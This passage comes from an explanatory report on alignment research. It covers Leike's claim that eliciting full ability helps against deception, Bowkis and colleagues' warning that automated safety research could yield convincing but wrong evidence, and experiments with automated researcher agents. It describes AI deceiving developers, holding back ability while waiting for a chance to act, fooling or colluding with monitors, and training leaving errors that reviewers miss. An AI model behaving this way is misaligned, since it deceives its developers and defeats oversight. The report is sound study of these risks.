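Weak-to-strong methods aim to draw out a model's full ability at a task, which researchers call elicitation. A model that secretly works against its developers is more worrying than one that merely underperforms, but Leike claimed that solving elicitation would also go a long way towards solving deception. He gave three arguments for this claim and invited his audience to disagree.

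Developers use some models to supervise others. If they could draw out the supervisors' full ability, less bad behaviour would go undetected. An agent could not then fool a monitor of similar size, as long as detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, which may not be true for every task. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots or cooperate with it.

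Leike's second argument was that a model using all its ability on the task has none left for plotting. He conceded that it could work normally until a rare opportunity came, but said it would still have to use some ability on each task to decide whether to act. That amount might be too small to measure. To notice that some ability was missing, developers would also need to know the model's full ability, and they have no known answers to measure it against on the tasks that matter most.

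The third argument was that developers could deliberately draw out a model's ability to deceive. They could train it to lie or to hide security flaws in code, check whether their defences caught it, and improve the defences if not. This tests the defences against capable deception, but a model trained to deceive may differ from one that learns to mislead as an unintended result of training. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' 2024 experiments on misleading answers, the automatic detector failed because of this difference.

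### Research that is hard to judge

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers, even without intending to deceive, could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that the next model is safe. Developers might then release a misaligned model by mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, on which experts may disagree. Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task but easy for people to judge. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because training on that judgement teaches a model to make errors that people will miss.

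Alignment research contains many such tasks. Developers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to decide how much its behaviour in safer tests reveals. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose that three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it 1 time in 1,000 if the tests are independent, but may miss it 1 time in 10 if they share a flawed assumption. Developers who wrongly treat the tests as independent could therefore be far too confident in their overall conclusion, even if every test is reported accurately.

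Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expected errors in research done by AI to be harder to find, because training for approval removes the ones that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and some of those mistakes are unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming\_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Later experiments expose earlier errors in most sciences, but an error in alignment research might be discovered only after developers had released the model.

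The experiments so far have used only problems that a program can score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) cites the warning by Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to choose such problems. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. This time the agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. For all ten kinds, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not used.

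The agents' best methods also outscored proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled. But the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results might not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks are only a proxy for how a model behaves after release.

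Anthropic hopes to connect the two kinds of research. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as research plans. But developers would have to predict whether the method would still work on these fuzzier tasks, because they could not compute the performance gap recovered.

Bowkis and colleagues saw the same difficulty in relying on generalisation from easier tasks. The main alternative is scalable oversight, which would improve the feedback on the hard tasks themselves. Bowkis and colleagues thought existing forms, including recursive reward modelling and debate, might fail because these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.
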